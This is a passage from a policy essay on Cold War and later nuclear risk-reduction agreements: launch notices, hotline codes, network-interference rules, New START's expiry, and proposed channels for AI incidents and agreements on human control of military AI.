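| 1988 launch notification agreement | Give 24 hours' notice of long-range and submarine missile launches | No end date |
| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | No harmful interference with command networks | No known withdrawal |
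| 2000 plan for a joint data exchange centre | Share warning data on missile launches | Never opened |
| 2002 Hague Code of Conduct | Announce ballistic missile and space launches | Voluntary; China is outside it |
| 2005 India-Pakistan agreement | Give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | No known withdrawal |
| 2009 China-Russia agreement | Announce certain missile and space launches | Extended in 2020 for ten years |

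### Reporting interference and asking for an explanation

The 1971 agreement has a clause specifically on interference with missile warning systems. It requires a government that detects interference to tell the other at once if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not require the other government to stop interfering. A state that finds an intruder in its network may prefer to keep quiet and watch what the intruder does. Its silence would rarely be a clear breach, because each side judges for itself whether there is a risk of war.

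To save time in an emergency, the two governments agreed in 1976 on six messages that either could send over the hotline as a code word and a number. "ATOM 222" reported that warning systems had detected unidentified objects, and "ATOM 333" reported interference with those systems. Both codes included a request for urgent clarification. "ATOM 444" reported an unsuccessful launch in which a missile without a nuclear warhead had strayed in a direction the other side might misinterpret. The National Security Archive believes the protocol stayed entirely secret until a presidential library released it in 2013.

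A government that receives code 222 or 333 must send any relevant information it has. This rule is the most awkward for a probing state, which would have to admit the probe, lie or break its promise. But the rival has to ask first, and the answer may come too late. In a Pentagon paper, *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, Drennon (1977) estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Incoming official messages had taken about ten minutes to translate.

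If warning crews reported a threat four minutes after a launch and the president immediately asked Moscow about it, he would not read the reply until about the nineteenth minute, even if Moscow answered at once. In Blair's timetable, he has to decide sometime from the seventeenth to the twentieth minute. A missile from a submarine could land before he read the reply. The codes make it faster to ask the question, but a reply in free text still needs translating.

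The risk reduction centres, which opened in April 1988, handle more routine traffic. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. The U.S. State Department says the two governments did not intend the centres to manage crises or replace the hotline, which they reserve for their leaders. Either side may also send messages as a sign of goodwill, so a government could use the link to explain an unusual flight that no treaty covers.

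Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that these ad hoc messages can help prevent crises, and that routine messaging kept a channel open as other contacts between the two countries dwindled. They admit it is hard to measure how much the centres have reduced the risk of war. The messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so the public usually learns of a notice only if one government mentions it.

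### What a launch notice contains

The 1988 agreement requires each side to tell the other the "planned date, launch area, and area of impact" for any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The 1971 agreement had required notice only if a missile would leave national territory toward the other country. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered launches into international waters through notices to sailors and pilots, but a country could warn of a hazard without identifying it as a missile. The Soviet training launch that alarmed NORAD in March 1980 ended in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil, but the 1988 agreement would have required Moscow to announce it.

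The notices can still be vague. According to the U.S. State Department's text of the agreement, a notice is valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation or a delay within that period. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare, and does not have to state the launch's purpose, what the missile carries or the path it will take.

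Such a notice helps most when the missile comes from the announced area and heads for the announced impact zone, because the crew then has good reason to think it is the test. However, as in March 1980, the crew may have to wait until the track shows where the missile will land.

The 1988 agreement applies only to the United States and Russia, and omits shorter-range missiles and most space rockets. More than 140 states have joined the broader Hague Code and promised to announce their ballistic missile and space launches, but the promise is not legally binding. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but their agreement omits cruise missiles. The United States and China have no publicly known comparable agreement, although the Pentagon acknowledged that Beijing gave some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

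All these systems depend on the notice reaching the people who watch the screens, which Norway's notice apparently failed to do in 1995. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow that would have got information to them more directly. American and Russian officers there would have shared data on launches that their warning systems detected, but disputes over taxes and liability helped to stop the project. The centre could have calmed a crew looking at one unexplained rocket, because the other side's officers could have confirmed that they saw no larger launch. It would also have shown a probing state some of what its rival's sensors had detected.

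### Rules on satellites, networks and mock attacks

Arms control treaties protected the satellites that each side used to check the other's compliance, but they did not clearly protect the whole warning system. An infrared satellite that records missile tests might count as a means of verification, but a computer that combines radar tracks for a duty crew probably would not.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities deals more directly with command and control networks. It forbids interfering with the other side's networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. It covers peacetime activities of armed forces near each other. Quietly copying files from a distant warning computer would probably not break the agreement, but causing the computer to fail might.

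The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea contains the clearest ban on provocation. It bars aircraft commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft over the high seas. Yet American fighters practised an attack on Soviet planes during the North Atlantic exercise of 1981, and Soviet bombers flew mock attacks on American carriers the following year. Both appear to have broken the rule. Neither government could have missed an open breach directed at its own forces, but this was not enough to prevent the mock attacks.

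### What changed when New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also banned interference with verification satellites and provided for inspections and data exchanges, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests still has a non-interference clause, but it protects the monitoring of explosions, not of missiles.

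The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that without a replacement for the treaty, each side would have fewer ways to see what the other was doing, and both would plan for the worst. The day the treaty expired, there were reports that the two governments might keep to its limits informally. Twelve days later, according to RFE/RL, a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, denied knowing of any such agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said the two countries were holding no arms control dialogue.

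The duty to announce launches outlasted New START because the 1988 agreement is separate and has no end date. When Russia suspended New START, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military commentator Igor Korotchenko urged the two governments to continue the notices they had exchanged under New START. He said these had let warning systems on both sides simply track a test, which made them less likely to mistake it for an attack.

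Either government can leave the 1988 agreement by giving 12 months' written notice, and neither is publicly known to have done so. The legal duty therefore appears to remain, although that does not prove that both sides still send every launch notice. If Russia or the United States stopped sending them, the other would find out at the next missile test, when its warning system detected an unannounced launch.

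At a summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia, also pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

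### Restraint in practice

Governments sometimes do more than the agreements require by postponing or cancelling tests they could legally announce and carry out. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert, the United States postponed a Minuteman III missile test to avoid any misunderstanding, and later cancelled it. In August it postponed another test while China held military exercises around Taiwan, then launched the missile later that month.

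These decisions show that American officials did not consider a notice a complete safeguard during a crisis. A rival might believe the launch was a test and still take it as a threat.

The United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California in November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen summit. The military said the test was "scheduled years ago and is not in response to world events" (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). A long-standing schedule makes it unlikely that the Air Force timed the launch to provoke a reaction, but intelligence officers could still study any reaction that followed.

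Russia gave notice before a real attack on 21 November 2024, when it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had informed the United States shortly beforehand through risk reduction channels. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an automatic notice had gone out 30 minutes before the launch, although Russia was not obliged to send one because of the missile's range. The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice for longer-range missiles, but half an hour was still enough to warn American crews, who would otherwise have had to identify the missile from its plume and track.

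This case also shows that a notice does not make a launch harmless, since Moscow used the channel to reassure one country while attacking another. American officers could reasonably believe the message because it fitted the war they were already watching. The same message would have been much less reassuring during a direct crisis between Russia and the United States.

### Applying the rules to four actions

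| Action | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An announced test of a long-range missile | Date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead | Purpose, payload and exact path |
| An unannounced flight that turns back before the border | Nothing, unless the crew simulates an attack on ships or aircraft at sea | The approach toward a warning radar |
| An intrusion into a warning network | The victim must report it if it could risk nuclear war; the intruder must not cause certain kinds of harm | Copying data without damage |
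| A launch announced as routine but designed to test a warning model | The same notice as for any other test | The hidden purpose |

The largest gap in these rules is for flights like those of the early 1980s, which stayed outside Soviet airspace. No launch agreement covers aircraft. In 1989 Washington and Moscow agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year, but a small group of aircraft flying toward a radar would not qualify as one.

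The rules on network intrusions mainly require states to discuss them. A state suspected of an intrusion is likely to deny involvement whether it is spying or preparing an attack, so the other side may learn little from its answer.

The fourth action would fully comply with the 1988 agreement. A state could send an accurate launch notice and still choose an unusual flight path or release objects that resemble warheads. It might also have mixed motives, since engineers could be testing a new missile while intelligence officers recorded which radars switched on.

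### Why notice spoils one probe and helps another

A state that wants to see how a rival reacts to surprise cannot announce its probe in advance. With a day's warning, the rival can put experienced officers on duty, tell every command post what to expect and keep its forces still, so the probing state learns how the system behaves when it is ready. A rule requiring honest notice of every probe would therefore remove much of the reason for covert probing.

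Reliable launch notices also make an unannounced launch more alarming. In another invented example, suppose there are 1,000 harmless launches for every launch that begins an attack. Without notices, a crew that detects a launch should put the chance of an attack at about 0.1%. Now suppose that states announce 99% of harmless launches, and that an attacker would send a false notice one time in ten.

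| Launch detected | Attacks per 1,000 harmless launches | Harmless launches | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 0.1 | 990 | about 0.01% |
| Unannounced | 0.9 | 10 | about 8% |

The crew has reason to worry about a tenth as much when a launch is announced, and about 80 times as much when it is not. The notices make ordinary tests safer, but they increase the risk a state takes when it uses an unannounced missile as a probe.

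This gives a prober a reason to issue a proper notice while concealing the launch's purpose. Staff will behave differently because they expect the launch, but a warning model will calculate the same score unless engineers also give it the notice, so the launch can still test the model. Because calm staff will reveal little of the result, such a launch would be most useful to a state that also had a spy or an intercepted data link inside the warning system.

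Announcing a probe could also make it more likely to affect later versions of the model. Engineers labeling the launch for retraining would have an official letter identifying it as a test, and so good reason to mark it as harmless. This would matter mainly if they trained the model only on difficult cases. They could reduce this danger without requiring any agreement by keeping unusual launches separate and checking how they change the model.

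### Agreements for autonomous systems

Some newer proposals try to adapt Cold War rules to software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The new agreement would provide a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

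The forum would be useful if an uncrewed aircraft flew toward a warning radar without its owner's orders. The owner could explain the fault and what it had changed. However, a radar operator can see where the aircraft flew but not why. If the owner falsely blamed the software, its rival would need the aircraft's internal records to prove the lie, and those would probably contain military secrets. Repeated "faults" near the same radar would be suspicious but would not prove that the owner was lying.

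Agreements on human control are even harder to check. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen two years later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

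A leader who made the final decision himself could keep the 2024 promise and still rely on a warning model that had misread a probe. Horowitz mentions possible agreements on human involvement in early warning, which would address this problem more directly. But other governments could not tell by satellite whether an officer had reviewed an alert carefully or approved it without reading it. They would need inspections, a defector or an accident to discover that a rival had removed the officer or reduced his role to pressing a button.

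### The channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The researcher Christopher LaRoche supports a hotline but asks how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu raises the more basic questions of whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end.

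The negotiators of 1976 settled similar questions in advance by listing the situations, giving each a code and requiring an answer to the urgent ones. An AI channel could have one code for "our software has entered your network without our approval" and another for "we have detected software that may be yours in a warning system". The sender could use either code before it knew the full cause.

A false reply would be much harder to notice than a missed one, especially if a private company owned the software. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) propose crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, but note that many such measures will have to involve the companies that build AI. After an incident like OpenAI's in 2026, an official answering a hotline may be unable to give a reliable answer within minutes.

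Shoker and colleagues argue that voluntary measures can start small and grow into formal rules. That would suit a channel between governments that distrust each other. They also note that governments can easily discard such measures, so the channel might disappear in the kind of crisis both sides created it for.

### Could states ban probing?

A ban on probing would be hard to apply because it would depend on motive. A missile test, a naval exercise or a reconnaissance flight may serve several purposes, so a state accused of probing could cite a legitimate one. A state could also use the ban to accuse a rival of probing whenever it found the rival's ordinary tests inconvenient.

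Rules about visible actions would be easier to enforce. States could promise to announce any group of bombers that would fly within an agreed distance of another nuclear power's border, and to extend launch notices to all missiles that a warning system might mistake for nuclear ones. Radars and satellites would detect most breaches, but detection would raise the same alarm that the rules were meant to prevent. The benefit would therefore come from discouraging later probes.

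States could also agree not to enter each other's warning networks for any purpose. Acton's argument about misread attacks is a reason for both sides to want such a rule. But a victim might never notice a careful intruder, and if it did find one, it might be unable to prove who sent it. Publishing the evidence could expose how the victim's own defences work. A state that feared a surprise attack would also give up a valuable source of intelligence without knowing whether its rival was complying.

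None of these rules would reveal a hidden second purpose behind an announced launch. The defender might become suspicious if a rival repeatedly tested missiles on unusual paths while the rival's listening ships waited near the same radar. Firm proof would probably have to come from inside the rival's government. Outsiders learned about the American flights of the early 1980s from a book of interviews published more than a decade later.
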